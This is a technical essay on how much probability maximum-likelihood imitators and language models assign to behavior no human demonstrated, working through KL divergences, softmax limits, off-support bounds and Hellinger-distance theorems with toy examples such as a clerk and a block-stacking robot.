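# Probability that maximum-likelihood imitators give to behavior no human demonstrated

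## Copying people by maximum likelihood, and what "never demonstrated" means

Imitation learning methods train a machine-learning model to act as people do, using recordings of their behavior rather than a stated goal or reward. The simplest method is behavior cloning. Engineers collect pairs of situations and actions, such as a view of the road and the driver's turn of the wheel, and fit a model that gives a probability for every available action in a given situation. The model acts by drawing an action at random according to those probabilities.

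Language models are first trained the same way. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behavior cloning. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so a model that gives every next token the right probability also gives every whole text the right probability.

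The demonstrator distribution, p, gives the true probabilities with which the recorded people act in each situation. The model's probabilities are q. For a language model, the demonstrator is everyone who wrote the training text, each weighted by their share of it.

### Log loss and its minimum

Training by maximum likelihood means adjusting the model until the recorded behavior is as probable as possible under q. In practice, this means minimizing log loss, which is −ln q(a) for the action a that the demonstrator took, averaged over the recordings. The loss on an action is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if the model gave it probability one half, 6.9 if it gave it one in a thousand, and infinite if it gave it zero.

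Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, list log loss among the strictly proper scoring rules, whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true distribution and nowhere else. The reason takes two lines. When actions come from p, the average log loss of q splits into two parts:

average log loss = H(p) + KL(p||q), where KL(p||q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/q(a)]

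H(p) is the entropy of the demonstrator, the unpredictability of the behavior itself, and no model can reduce it. The second part is the forward KL (KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence), the average excess log loss of q over p. Because ln t is never more than t − 1, and equals it only at t = 1,

−KL(p||q) = Σ p(a) ln [q(a)/p(a)] ≤ (total q on actions with p(a) > 0) − 1 ≤ 0

The forward KL is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. If q could be any distribution and the training loss were averaged over the demonstrator's true behavior, training would produce a perfect copy, which gives zero probability to actions the demonstrator never takes.

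Log loss is also "local", meaning that it depends only on the probability the model gave to the action that occurred (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). How the model divides the remaining probability among the other actions doesn't affect the loss for that observation. Putting probability on the wrong actions raises the loss only because probabilities sum to one, which leaves less for the right ones.

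### Forward and reverse KL in a three-action example

The reverse KL, KL(q||p), makes the same comparison but averages over the model's actions instead of the demonstrator's. The two can differ sharply, and the difference depends on the support of p, the set of behaviors to which p gives nonzero probability. The off-support mass is the total probability q gives to behaviors outside that set.

Take a clerk who handles one kind of letter. The clerk answers 60% of them, files 40%, and never shreds one. Two models try to copy the clerk:

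| | Answers | Files | Shreds | Average log loss | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.673 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.778 | 0.105 | infinite |
| Model B | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 | 2.764 | 2.091 | 0.503 |

Model A shreds one letter in ten and has a forward KL of only 0.105. Model B takes only actions the clerk would take, but it hardly ever files, so it incurs a loss of 6.9 each time the clerk files a letter. Its forward KL is about twenty times Model A's. Under reverse KL the order flips, and Model A's score is infinite because the clerk gives shredding zero probability. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, similarly explain that forward KL heavily penalizes failing to cover the demonstrations but does not explicitly penalize generating outliers.

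*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) writes the objective of behavior cloning as the forward KL between demonstrator and learner, averaged over the situations the demonstrator meets. The choice of divergence would not matter if the model could match the demonstrator exactly. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes that every such divergence would then have the same optimum, the demonstrator's own distribution.

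A model class is misspecified when it does not contain the demonstrator distribution. If the only models available are A and B, maximum likelihood with plenty of data selects Model A, the one that shreds letters, and more data will not change the choice.

Real model classes have more than two members, but they are misspecified too. Rohatgi and colleagues give the examples of a limited-capacity model fitted to the distribution of all text on the internet and of robots that lack information their demonstrators had. Aboulalaâ treats misspecification as the general case for language models. The true distribution lies outside the family, so training moves toward the member with the smallest forward KL. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) makes a similar claim about forecasting, that minimizing the average score will not recover the true distribution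 in most practical applications.

One such limit is in the last layer of a language model. The model compresses the context into a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers and scores each token by an inner product with that vector. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the scores cannot all vary independently. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) traces errors in next-token probabilities, including probability on tokens outside the support, to this "softmax bottleneck". The softmax also gives every token a probability above zero, so wherever people's probability is exactly zero, a standard language model has some off-support mass, though it may be negligibly small.

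### Three meanings of "never demonstrated"

People use "behavior no human demonstrated" for at least three different things, and the difference decides whether probability on such behavior is a fault.

"Never demonstrated" can mean behavior that people do produce but that is absent from the training data. The total probability of such behavior under p is called the missing mass, and there is a body of theorems about it. For long stretches of text, the missing mass is close to 1. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, indexed the Pile, a training corpus of 334 billion tokens, and compared it with Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the corpus was collected. In the new human text, 5% of the two-token strings and 98% of the ten-token strings were absent from the Pile.

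A model must give such text some probability to be useful. One that only reproduced the corpus would give probability zero to almost any new document, and so incur infinite log loss on it. Unrestricted training on a finite dataset leads to such a model, because the derivation above, with the dataset in place of p, makes the dataset itself the optimum. Generalization comes from restrictions on the model. Aboulalaâ explains that a language model represents similar contexts by nearby vectors, so an observation in one context carries over to others that the corpus never contained. This sharing also makes it hard to raise the probability of unseen human sentences without raising that of some sentences nobody would write.

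Switching to reverse KL would not avoid the problem if the model were compared only with the dataset. Li and Malik (2018), in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, observe that the model would then have to give zero probability to everything outside the dataset, which would effectively prohibit generalization. The case for reverse KL assumes access to the true distribution, which nobody has.

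Novelty relative to the corpus is not a sign of inhuman behavior either. Merrill and colleagues found that 93% of the ten-token strings generated by Pythia-12B, a model trained on the Pile, were new, a smaller share than in human text. The model's two-token strings were new slightly more often than people's, 8% compared with 5%. Some of that difference may be odd pairings that no one would write, but we can't tell by counting novel strings.

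"Never demonstrated" can also mean behavior that people produce very rarely. As Aboulalaâ remarks, ungrammatical sentences have a small but nonzero probability in the probability distribution of a language. The same goes for typing errors, abuse and deliberate nonsense. A perfect copy would produce all of these at the human rate. They are within the support of the human distribution, but a model can still give them too much probability. A model that gives probability one in a thousand to something people do one time in a million is overspread, meaning that it gives a low-probability region more total probability than the demonstrator does.

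Finally, the phrase can mean behavior that no person would produce in that situation. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, says the main safety advantage of a copying agent is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". Only this last kind of behavior contradicts that claim, because someone would eventually produce the unrecorded and rare kinds.

The last meaning needs three qualifications. First, support depends on the situation, since a clerk who shreds advertising may never shred a letter from a customer. Second, it depends on who the demonstrators are. For a model of internet text, they include swindlers and people writing fiction about murderers, so a great deal of harmful behavior is well within the support. Third, exact zeros are partly an idealization. Anyone can type any short string, so p may have no true zeros for short texts, and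 "off-support" then has to mean something like "so improbable that no realistic number of people would ever produce it". Measurements of off-support mass in ordinary text therefore depend on a judgment about where to draw that line. Experiments with artificial demonstrators avoid this problem because the researchers set the demonstrators' probabilities themselves.

Behavior outside the support can be good. Christiano's essay describes a robot that copies a human who stacks blocks fast, but the robot can stack them only slowly. The human wants it to stack them slowly and successfully, though the human never does this.

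### Capacity error and estimation error

Two kinds of error can make an imitator give probability to behavior the demonstrator would never produce. Capacity error remains even with unlimited data, because the model class cannot represent the demonstrator. Estimation error comes from finite data and imperfect training, and can occur even when the class contains a perfect copy of the demonstrator.

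The clerk example shows both capacity error and estimation error. With only Models A and B available, the capacity error is 0.105 nats, the forward KL of the better model. Suppose the training data consist of three letters and the clerk answered all of them, which happens about one time in five. Maximum likelihood then selects Model B, which gives that record a probability near 1, while Model A gives it 0.16. The forward KL rises to 2.091 nats, and the extra 1.99 nats are estimation error. Here the unlucky sample removed the shredding, but in a richer model class estimation error can just as easily add it. A learner that has seen 1,000 letters and no shredding cannot tell a clerk who never shreds from one who shreds one letter in a thousand. If the learner keeps some probability for unseen actions, it may give some of that probability to shredding.

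For language models, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) splits the loss along these lines. Its formula for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the entropy of text. The second term is the shortfall of the best model of that size, and the third is the further shortfall from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) concludes that more data barely lowers the loss when the model-size term is much larger than the data term, and that more parameters barely lower it when the data term is much larger.

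The sizes of the terms depend on the fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure and found that the original optimizer had stopped too early. With their corrected coefficients, a model the size of Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) has a capacity term of about 0.08 nats per token and an estimation term of about the same size. The original coefficients, before rounding, give about 0.09 and 0.14. Even the corrected split is uncertain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of training runs and found that, for each set, widely different coefficients fit the observed losses at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest training run, these fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach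 a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146.

A loss figure of this kind also doesn't show which actions received the misplaced probability. A third model of the clerk, which answers 80% of letters, files 20% and shreds none, has a forward KL of 0.105, the same as Model A's to three decimals. Average log loss therefore doesn't distinguish Model A, which shreds a tenth of the letters, from the third model, which only answers too many.

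The first question is how much off-support mass a given shortfall in loss permits or forces, and how much trained models have. The second is what that mass consists of, since a garbled word is very different from a competent plan that no person would carry out. The third is how often sampling reaches it, because a probability too small to notice in one draw can matter over billions of draws.

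## What the forward KL objective forces a limited model to do

The effect is easiest to calculate when the action is a single number, such as the angle of a lever. Let the demonstrator distribution p be an equal mixture of two Gaussians (bell curves), centered at −3 and +3, each with variance 0.25. Half of the demonstrator's actions fall near −3, half fall near +3, and almost none fall in between. The model class contains all individual Gaussians, with any mean m and variance s², but no mixtures. Assume unlimited data, so all error is capacity error.

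### One Gaussian fitted to two

The log loss of a Gaussian on an action x is ½ ln(2πs²) + (x − m)²/(2s²). To average it over the demonstrator's actions, we only need the average squared distance from m. The variance of p is 9.25, made up of 0.25 within each peak and 3² = 9 from the distance of the peaks to the center. The mean of p is 0, so a model centered at m has an average squared distance of 9.25 + m², and

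average log loss = ½ ln(2πs²) + (9.25 + m²)/(2s²)

The loss is lowest at m = 0 and s² = 9.25. The fitted model's most likely action is therefore 0, which the demonstrator practically never takes. About 26% of the model's actions fall within 1 of zero, roughly 8,000 times the demonstrator's 0.003%. About 52% fall more than three standard deviations from both peaks, using each peak's standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.27% of the demonstrator's.

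Strictly speaking, none of this is off-support mass, because a Gaussian has some density everywhere. It is overspread, and an extreme case of it.

The alternatives within the class are worse on log loss:

| Model | Share within 1 of zero | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide Gaussian, mean 0, variance 9.25 | 26% | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Narrow Gaussian on one peak, variance 0.25 | 0.003% | 35.3 | 0.69 |
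| Narrow Gaussian at 0, variance 0.25 | 95% | 17.3 | 13.9 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 0.003% | 0 | 0 |

A narrow model on the right-hand peak produces only actions the demonstrator would take. But half of the demonstrator's actions come from the left-hand peak, which is 12 standard deviations away. Each of those actions adds 72 nats to the loss, which brings the forward KL to about 35 nats. The wide model avoids such a large loss by covering both peaks, which means it must also cover the gap between them.

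A tighter limit on the variance makes the result worse. If the variance must stay at 0.25, only the narrow models in the table are available. Maximum likelihood selects the one centered at zero, because its forward KL is half that of the one centered on a peak, and this model puts 95% of its probability where the demonstrator never goes. Ke and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a driver who passes an obstacle on either side, discussed below with the other driving and robot experiments.

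The last row of the table shows the result without the limit. A class that allows two components contains p itself, so the same forward KL objective can reach zero, and the share near zero falls from 26% to 0.003%. A single Gaussian trained on the reverse KL would fit one peak and leave the gap empty. The overspread in this example therefore needs both the forward KL and a class that is too small.

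### Mode covering and mode seeking

A peak of a distribution is also called a mode, and researchers call the forward KL mode-covering and the reverse KL mode-seeking. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) calls the wide fit "mean matching" and mentions it as a possible reason why models trained by maximum likelihood produce images with poor fidelity.

In the forward KL, a mode the model neglects counts at its full human frequency, and the log ratio there can grow without limit. In the reverse KL, a mode the model never visits doesn't enter the sum at all. *CoDMD* (2026) gives an exact formula for a p made of separate, non-overlapping parts. If q stays inside a part that has weight w, then

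KL(q||p) = KL(q||that part) − ln w

A model that copies one part of human behavior perfectly and never produces the rest has a reverse KL of −ln w, where w is that part's share of human behavior. This is 0.69 nats when the share is half, as in the table, and 4.6 nats when it is 1%.

Zucchet and Linderman (2026) show in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that the forward and reverse KL have the same gradient, to first order, once q is close to p. They also found exceptions to the reverse KL's tendency to seek modes. They trained small softmax models to reproduce given probabilities over 64 tokens. Under the reverse KL, the models were usually less spread out than their targets, but they were more spread out when there were too many contexts for their capacity or the targets were very diffuse. In their experiments with large language models, the reverse KL did not increase the average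 spread.

Neither covering all the modes nor dropping some is a defect in itself. Li and Malik point out that a model can produce more plausible samples by dropping modes, so better samples don't show that it has learned the distribution better. Some engineers want coverage. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TMPO*, built a mode-covering objective to stop image generators from producing only a few compositions, and report 9.1% more diversity than the best earlier methods.

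### The same compromise in a softmax

Tokens have no natural order, but the vectors that a language model's last layer uses to score them place some tokens between others, and probability can leak into those in between. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* illustrates the softmax bottleneck with a toy model that has one dimension and three tokens, which is small enough to solve by hand.

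Suppose a panel answers half of its applications "yes" and half "no", and never "maybe". The three tokens have the one-dimensional vectors +1, −1 and 0. The context supplies a single number h, so the scores are h, −h and 0. The scores of "yes" and "no" cancel in the average, which leaves

average log loss = ln(eʰ + 1 + e⁻ʰ)

The forward KL is lowest at h = 0, where all three scores are equal, so the best model in the class gives each answer, including "maybe", probability one third. Its forward KL is ln 1.5, or about 0.41 nats. Raising h would make "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. Any change in h that makes "maybe" less likely also lowers the probability of one of the two answers that people gave.

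The loss for the Gaussian fit depended on p only through its mean and variance, so two narrow peaks and one wide hump with the same mean and variance gave the same fit. Similarly, in a softmax layer with fixed token vectors, the loss in a given context depends on p only through the average vector of the tokens people use. At the minimum, q has the same average vector as p, provided the rest of the network can produce the best context vector. The vector for "maybe" is the average of the vectors for "yes" and "no", so q can match p's average and still give probability to "maybe".

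A second dimension fixes the problem. If "yes" and "no" have a second coordinate of 1, "maybe" has a second coordinate of 0, and the context supplies a weight g for that coordinate, then the probability of "maybe" becomes 1/(1 + 2eᵍ). This is about 2 in 100,000 at g = 10 and keeps falling as g grows, but it never reaches zero at any finite g. The slope of the loss with respect to g equals minus the probability of "maybe", so the gradient that lowers this probability shrinks in proportion to it.

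Zucchet and Linderman prove a general result about how much spread such a compromise adds. Their subject is distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities of a "teacher", but ordinary training on text is the special case where the teachers are the people who wrote it. Imagine multiplying all of the student's scores by a constant c. At an optimum, a small change in c cannot alter the average loss, and setting that derivative to zero gives

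average score of tokens drawn from q = average score of tokens drawn from p

Log probabilities are scores minus a constant for each context, so the same equality holds for them. The average log loss of q on the demonstrator's tokens therefore equals the entropy of q. Since that loss is H(p) + KL(p||q),

H(q) = H(p) + KL(p||q)

with every term averaged over the demonstrator's contexts. In the panel example, this reads 1.10 = 0.69 + 0.41. The same argument works for the Gaussian fit, where it reads 2.53 = 1.42 + 1.11. Zucchet and Linderman found that the entropy of language models matched their loss in this way after pretraining and after supervised fine-tuning.

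At its optimum, a model that falls short of the demonstrator is thus more spread out than the demonstrator, on average, by exactly its shortfall. The identity doesn't determine where the extra spread goes. For example, a model that gives equal probability to two actions people take 60% and 40% of the time is too spread out, even though it takes only actions that people take.

### What leaking and missing cost

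The forward KL penalizes probability outside the data's support only indirectly, through the probability that human actions lose. Aboulalaâ writes that it puts "zero penalty" on such probability, which is true of the individual terms in the sum. If the model q puts a fraction ε of its probability outside the support of the human distribution p and is otherwise proportional to p, every human action loses the same fraction, and the forward KL is −ln(1 − ε). For small ε this is almost exactly ε, so putting one millionth of the probability outside the support adds about a millionth of a nat.

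Now compare a model that gives one millionth to something people do 1% of the time, and shares the freed probability among the rest in proportion:

0.01 ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.082 nats

If a model gives a probability of one in a million to something people never do, this adds 0.000001 nats to the forward KL. If the model gives the same probability to something people do one time in a hundred, it adds about 80,000 times as much.

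Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) argue in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that, to reach a low loss on new text, a language model must either learn which words have zero probability under the true distribution, which is difficult because language is complicated, or hedge by placing some probability on unexpected words in every context. The figures above show why hedging is so worthwhile when the zeros are uncertain.

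The large penalty for missing a behavior applies mainly to common behavior, however. The penalty is infinite if the model gives the behavior zero probability, but it grows slowly as the probability approaches zero. For a 1% behavior, each further tenfold cut in probability adds only 0.023 nats. Cutting a one-in-a-million behavior to one in a trillion adds about 0.000013 nats in total. A forward KL of 0.001 nats guarantees that the model gives a 1% behavior at least 0.62%, but it guarantees practically no minimum for a one-in-a-million behavior. So a model can put far too much probability on things nobody does and also put almost none on some of the rare things people do.

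Small errors inside the support increase the loss even less. When two actions each have probability one half, moving a thousandth of the probability from one to the other adds 0.000002 nats, while leaking a thousandth to actions outside the support adds 0.001. If training could adjust every probability separately, it would remove leaks long before it finished correcting proportions. Leaks remain where the model class can't cover the demonstrated actions without also giving probability to others, as with "maybe" when it covers "yes" and "no", or where there isn't yet enough data to establish that an action is absent.

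### A ceiling on off-support mass

Because every leak has a cost, the forward KL limits how much leakage there can be. Let S be the support of p, and q(S) the total probability that q gives to it. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so

−KL(p||q) = Σ p(a) ln [q(a)/p(a)] ≤ ln Σ q(a) = ln q(S), with both sums over S

Taking exponentials gives q(S) ≥ exp(−KL(p||q)), and therefore

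off-support mass ≤ 1 − exp(−KL(p||q))

*RAMAC* (Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani, 2025) proves this bound for behavior cloning in a single situation. The bound also holds for averages over situations, because its right-hand side is concave in the KL, so computing it from the average KL gives a value at least as large as the average of the single-situation bounds.

An exact formula shows when a model reaches the ceiling. Baumann, Hein and colleagues (2026), in *Parity Supervision as a Driver of Generalization in Quantum Generative Modeling*, split the forward KL into a "support leakage" term and terms for errors inside the support. Combining the latter into one gives

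KL(p||q) = ln [1/q(S)] + KL(p||q within S)

where "q within S" is q after deleting everything off the support and rescaling. A model reaches the ceiling when the second term is zero, meaning that its only fault is the leak. The clerk's Model A is such a case. Its forward KL of 0.105 nats allows up to 10% off-support mass, and it shreds 10% of the letters. The "maybe" model is another, since 1 − exp(−0.41) is one third. For the third clerk model, which never shreds, the whole 0.105 nats is in the second term. A given forward KL therefore permits a certain amount of off-support mass and never by itself forces any. Only the shape of the model class can do that.

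*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* proves a related bound for single tokens. If the model's log probability for every token is at most δ below the true value, then its probability for any token is at most 1 − exp(−δ) above the true value. This bound also covers tokens people do use, but it depends on the model's worst underestimate. The forward KL averages the same errors, so it is never larger than δ, and the KL bound is at least as tight for the total probability of tokens people never use.

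The ceiling barely changes even if people give every action some nonzero probability. Let S be a set of actions that accounts for all but one millionth of human behavior. Grouping actions into "inside S" and "outside S" cannot increase the KL, and working through the two-outcome case shows that the ceiling rises by at most about 0.000015.

The ceiling quickly becomes uninformative for whole texts. A text's forward KL is the sum of its tokens' forward KLs, averaged over contexts that people wrote. At 0.001 nats per token, a text of 1,000 tokens has a forward KL of 1 nat, and the ceiling is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. A model could reach this ceiling by giving 0.1% of its probability to impossible tokens at each step and making no other error, because a single impossible token puts the whole text outside the support. The model would need a forward KL of about 0.00001 nats per token to bring the ceiling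 for 1,000 tokens below 1%.

Present models are far from that. Chinchilla's capacity term of about 0.08 nats per token allows a model to put up to 8% of its probability outside the support of the data distribution at a single token, and up to 99.97% across a sequence of 100 tokens.

These figures are upper bounds, not estimates. The same 0.08 nats could come entirely from wrong proportions among things people do write, in which case the model would give no probability to text that nobody writes. The theorems in the next section address how errors grow with sequence length.

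### How much leaks, and where

A softmax gives every token some probability, even tokens that have zero probability under the true distribution (off-support tokens). Hewitt and colleagues propose a simple picture in which a language model's distribution is a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one over the whole vocabulary. In their example, the nearly uniform part has a weight of at most 20%. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, no single off-support token could then have a probability much above 4 in a million, though all of them together could have almost 20%.

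Hewitt and colleagues call this an idealized assumption. They also suggest a cause of the hedging unrelated to model capacity. Language models often see each training text only once, so they must hedge about new data at every training step. If so, at least part of the probability they give to undemonstrated behavior is due to estimation error, which better training could reduce.

In the panel example, softmax capacity error puts all of the leaked probability on one token, "maybe", rather than spreading it thinly, because the token vectors place "maybe" halfway between two things people do say. Such a leak can make an impossible token more probable than a possible one. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* shows an apparent case in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, where some implausible tokens after the word "Taylor" have higher probabilities than many plausible ones.

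A token drawn from a nearly uniform distribution is usually garbage that a reader would notice, but a token that the model places between two real alternatives can be a fluent answer that no one on the panel would give. Losing a given amount of probability to either kind of token raises the forward KL by the same amount.

### A robot that cannot stack fast

Christiano's block-stacking robot, for which the behavior outside the support is the one the user wants, gives different answers under the two divergences.

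In the version on Arbital, the human stacks the blocks successfully in about 3 seconds on 95% of trials. On the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks only by taking 10 seconds, but it can fail in a way that looks nearly the same as the human's failures. A policy for the robot amounts to one number, r, the probability that it fails:

| | Fast success | Failure | Slow success |
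|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Robot | 0 | r | 1 − r |

The forward KL is infinite for every value of r, because the robot gives zero probability to something the human does 95% of the time. Maximum likelihood therefore cannot rank the robot's policies. A robot that always stacks slowly has the same loss as one that always knocks the pile over.

The reverse KL does rank them. *ReFORM* (2026) proves that the reverse KL is infinite whenever a policy puts any probability outside the demonstrator's support. Slow success is outside that support, so the reverse KL is infinite for every policy with r below 1. At r = 1, where the robot fails every time, it is ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats. This is the *CoDMD* formula again, with the robot confined to the 5% of human behavior it can reproduce.

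Christiano writes that always failing minimizes the KL divergence between the robot's behavior and the human's, but doesn't specify the direction. The calculation supports this only for the reverse KL. Christiano also says that always failing makes the robot and the human hardest to tell apart. But an ideal observer who sees one trial, and initially thinks the robot and the human equally likely, correctly identifies which one acted 97.5% of the time, whether the robot always fails or fails on 5% of trials and otherwise stacks slowly.

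A small change in the setup makes the forward KL finite. Suppose that whenever the robot tries to stack the blocks, it has a one-in-a-million chance of finishing in 3 seconds. Fast success then has probability (1 − r)/1,000,000. The part of the average log loss that depends on r is −0.95 ln(1 − r) − 0.05 ln r, which is lowest at r = 0.05. Maximum likelihood now selects a robot that fails as often as the human does and stacks the blocks on the other 95% of trials. Its forward KL is about 13 nats, and nearly all of its successes are slow ones that the human never produces. Minimizing the reverse KL still selects a robot that always fails.

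Here the mode-covering tendency that filled the gap between the two Gaussians produces what the user wants, but only because the robot's rare fast successes come from the same attempts as its slow ones. The objective does not distinguish slow success, which is useful, from any other behavior that accompanies an attempt. If the robot's attempts usually ended with the blocks thrown across the room, and one in a million ended in a fast success, maximum likelihood would select a model that throws the blocks 95% of the time.

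Christiano's own response was to change the demonstrations. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the human still has to complete the task but tries to do it in a way that an evaluator would mistake for the machine's, while the machine tries to pass for the human. A human who learns in this way to stack the blocks in 10 seconds adds slow successes to the support of the demonstrations. If the human still fails on 5% of trials, the robot can then match the human exactly, and both divergences can reach zero. The method requires a way of completing the task that both can manage. In Christiano's example, it fails when the human can move only by walking and the machine can move only by crawling.

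## Theorems on learners that cannot represent the demonstrator

Forward KL adds up over the tokens of a text, so its upper bound on off-support mass soon approaches 100% as the text gets longer. The theorems on how error grows with length instead use Hellinger distance, which has a maximum however long the text is.

### Hellinger distance

The squared Hellinger distance between the demonstrator distribution and the model is

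D²(p, q) = Σ (√p(a) − √q(a))²

It is 0 when q equals p and 2 when the two have no action in common. (Some papers halve it.) Unlike the KL divergences, it is symmetric and always finite. For an action outside the support, p(a) is zero and the term is simply q(a). Those terms add up to the off-support mass, and the remaining terms cannot be negative, so

off-support mass ≤ D²(p, q)

The same holds for whole sequences, with D² measuring the distance between the two distributions over complete texts.

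Hellinger distance and log loss can rank models differently. The clerk's Model A, which shreds 10% of letters, has a D² of 0.103. The model that answers 80% of letters and shreds none has the same forward KL but a D² of 0.049.

Rohatgi and colleagues choose this measure because it limits how much worse the model can perform than the demonstrator. If every sequence gets a score between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at most D below the demonstrator's.

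### When the class contains the demonstrator

The reassuring case is a theorem by Foster, Block and Misra, which Rohatgi and colleagues take as their starting point. Suppose a class contains |Π| models, one of which is the demonstrator distribution, and maximum likelihood picks a model using n independent training sequences. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D²(p, q) ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n

For a million models, 10,000 sequences and δ = 1%, the bound implies that at most 0.37% of the model's sequences fall outside the support, regardless of their length. Longer sequences offer more chances for error, but they also contain more evidence about which model is right.

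The length can still matter through the size of the class, because ln|Π| grows in proportion to the length if a model has separate parameters for each position.

For a large language model, the bound is too loose to use in this form. If we count every setting of Chinchilla's 16-bit parameters as a separate model, the bound falls below 1 only after about 1.6 trillion training sequences, more than the number of tokens Chinchilla was trained on. Refined versions count only models that differ noticeably, but they still assume that one of those models exactly matches the demonstrator.

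### When it does not

Without that assumption, minimizing log loss can select a model much worse than the best one available. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this with a small example in their Proposition D.7.

A clerk writes A or B in each of the 100 boxes on a form. On routine forms and renewals, the clerk writes A in every box. On appeals, which are one form in 1,000, the clerk writes B in every box. Renewals are 23% of all forms. Only two models are available:

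- One model copies the clerk exactly except on appeals, where it writes B in each box with probability one in ten and A otherwise.
- The other copies the clerk exactly except on renewals, where it writes B in the first box one time in five.

| | Fails on appeals | Fails on renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Forms completed as the clerk never would | 0.1% | 4.6% |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.002 | 0.049 |
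| Forward KL (nats) | 0.230 | 0.051 |

Maximum likelihood selects the model that fails on renewals, even though its off-support mass is 46 times the other model's. The other model gives the clerk's real response to an appeal a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which adds 230 nats to the loss for every appeal in the data. For anyone using the model, 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is no worse than 10⁻¹⁰, since the model gets the appeal wrong either way. Log loss keeps rising with every box, while the Hellinger distance on an appeal is bounded.

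In the construction, the share of renewals rises in proportion to the number of boxes, so the selected model gets worse on longer forms. With 10 boxes, it completes 0.5% of forms in a way the clerk never would, and with 400 boxes, 18%. The rejected model does this on 0.1% of forms at any length. In general, the best model in the class can be within ε² of the demonstrator in squared Hellinger distance while log loss selects a model whose error is of the order of ε² times the length, until the error reaches a constant.

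A matching upper bound shows that the growth is no worse than this if the demonstrator's probability for an action is never more than W times the model's. For a fixed level of confidence, the selected model's error is then at most on the order of length × ln W times the best available error, plus terms that vanish with more data. A softmax meets the condition if its scores are bounded. With scores between −10 and 10 and 50,000 tokens, no token's probability can fall below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so ln W is at most 31.

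Without such a limit, log loss can fail badly even on a single decision (Proposition D.8). Suppose each form has one box, 1% of forms are appeals and the rest are renewals. One model is perfect on renewals but gives the right answer on appeals a probability of e⁻⁹⁹. A second model is perfect on appeals but wrong on a fifth of renewals. Their forward KLs are 0.99 and 0.22 nats, so maximum likelihood selects the second model, which is wrong on 20% of all forms, over the first, which is wrong on 1%.

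These are worst cases, with two-member classes designed to make log loss fail. They also require a model in the class that is close to the demonstrator on whole sequences. If a language model's capacity error is 0.08 nats per token, even the best model in its class may be nearly as far as possible from the demonstrator on a text of 1,000 tokens, and multiplying that distance by the length adds no information. Rohatgi and colleagues doubt that this way of measuring misspecification is meaningful for language-model pretraining.

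The theorems also concern total distance, of which off-support mass is only one part. Suppose we change the example so that on renewals the clerk writes B in the first box half of the time, and the model that fails on appeals copies this exactly. The other model still writes B there one time in five. Its forward KL is again 0.051 nats, so maximum likelihood still selects it, and its squared Hellinger distance still grows with the length of the form. But it now has no off-support mass, because its only error is writing B too rarely. Proving that error grows with length therefore doesn't establish that the probability of undemonstrated behavior also grows.

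### Avoiding the growth, and what it costs to compute

The training data contain enough information to avoid the growth. The ρ-estimator, a method by the statisticians Baraud and Birgé, compares models in pairs and selects the one whose worst comparison is least bad. For each training sequence, it takes the ratio x of the two models' probabilities and computes

τ(x) = (√(1/x) − 1) / (√(1/x) + 1)

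This behaves much like −ln x, up to a constant factor, when the models roughly agree, but it always stays between −1 and 1. An appeal with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ therefore counts as one bad form, not as 230 nats. With plenty of data, the ρ-estimator selects the better of the two models, the one that fails on appeals.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for sequences of any length, the learner's error is at most a constant times that of the best model it can represent, plus a term that shrinks with more data. The constant in their proof is 68, so the guarantee limits the probability of behavior the demonstrator would never produce only if the best model's squared distance from the demonstrator is below about 0.015.

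The method is hard to compute because it has to search for a model and its strongest rival at the same time, using probabilities of whole sequences that don't split into a sum over tokens. It takes little compute only when there are a handful of candidates. Rohatgi and colleagues use it this way to choose among models that ordinary training has produced from separate portions of the data, which protects against an unlucky sample but doesn't remove the growth with length.

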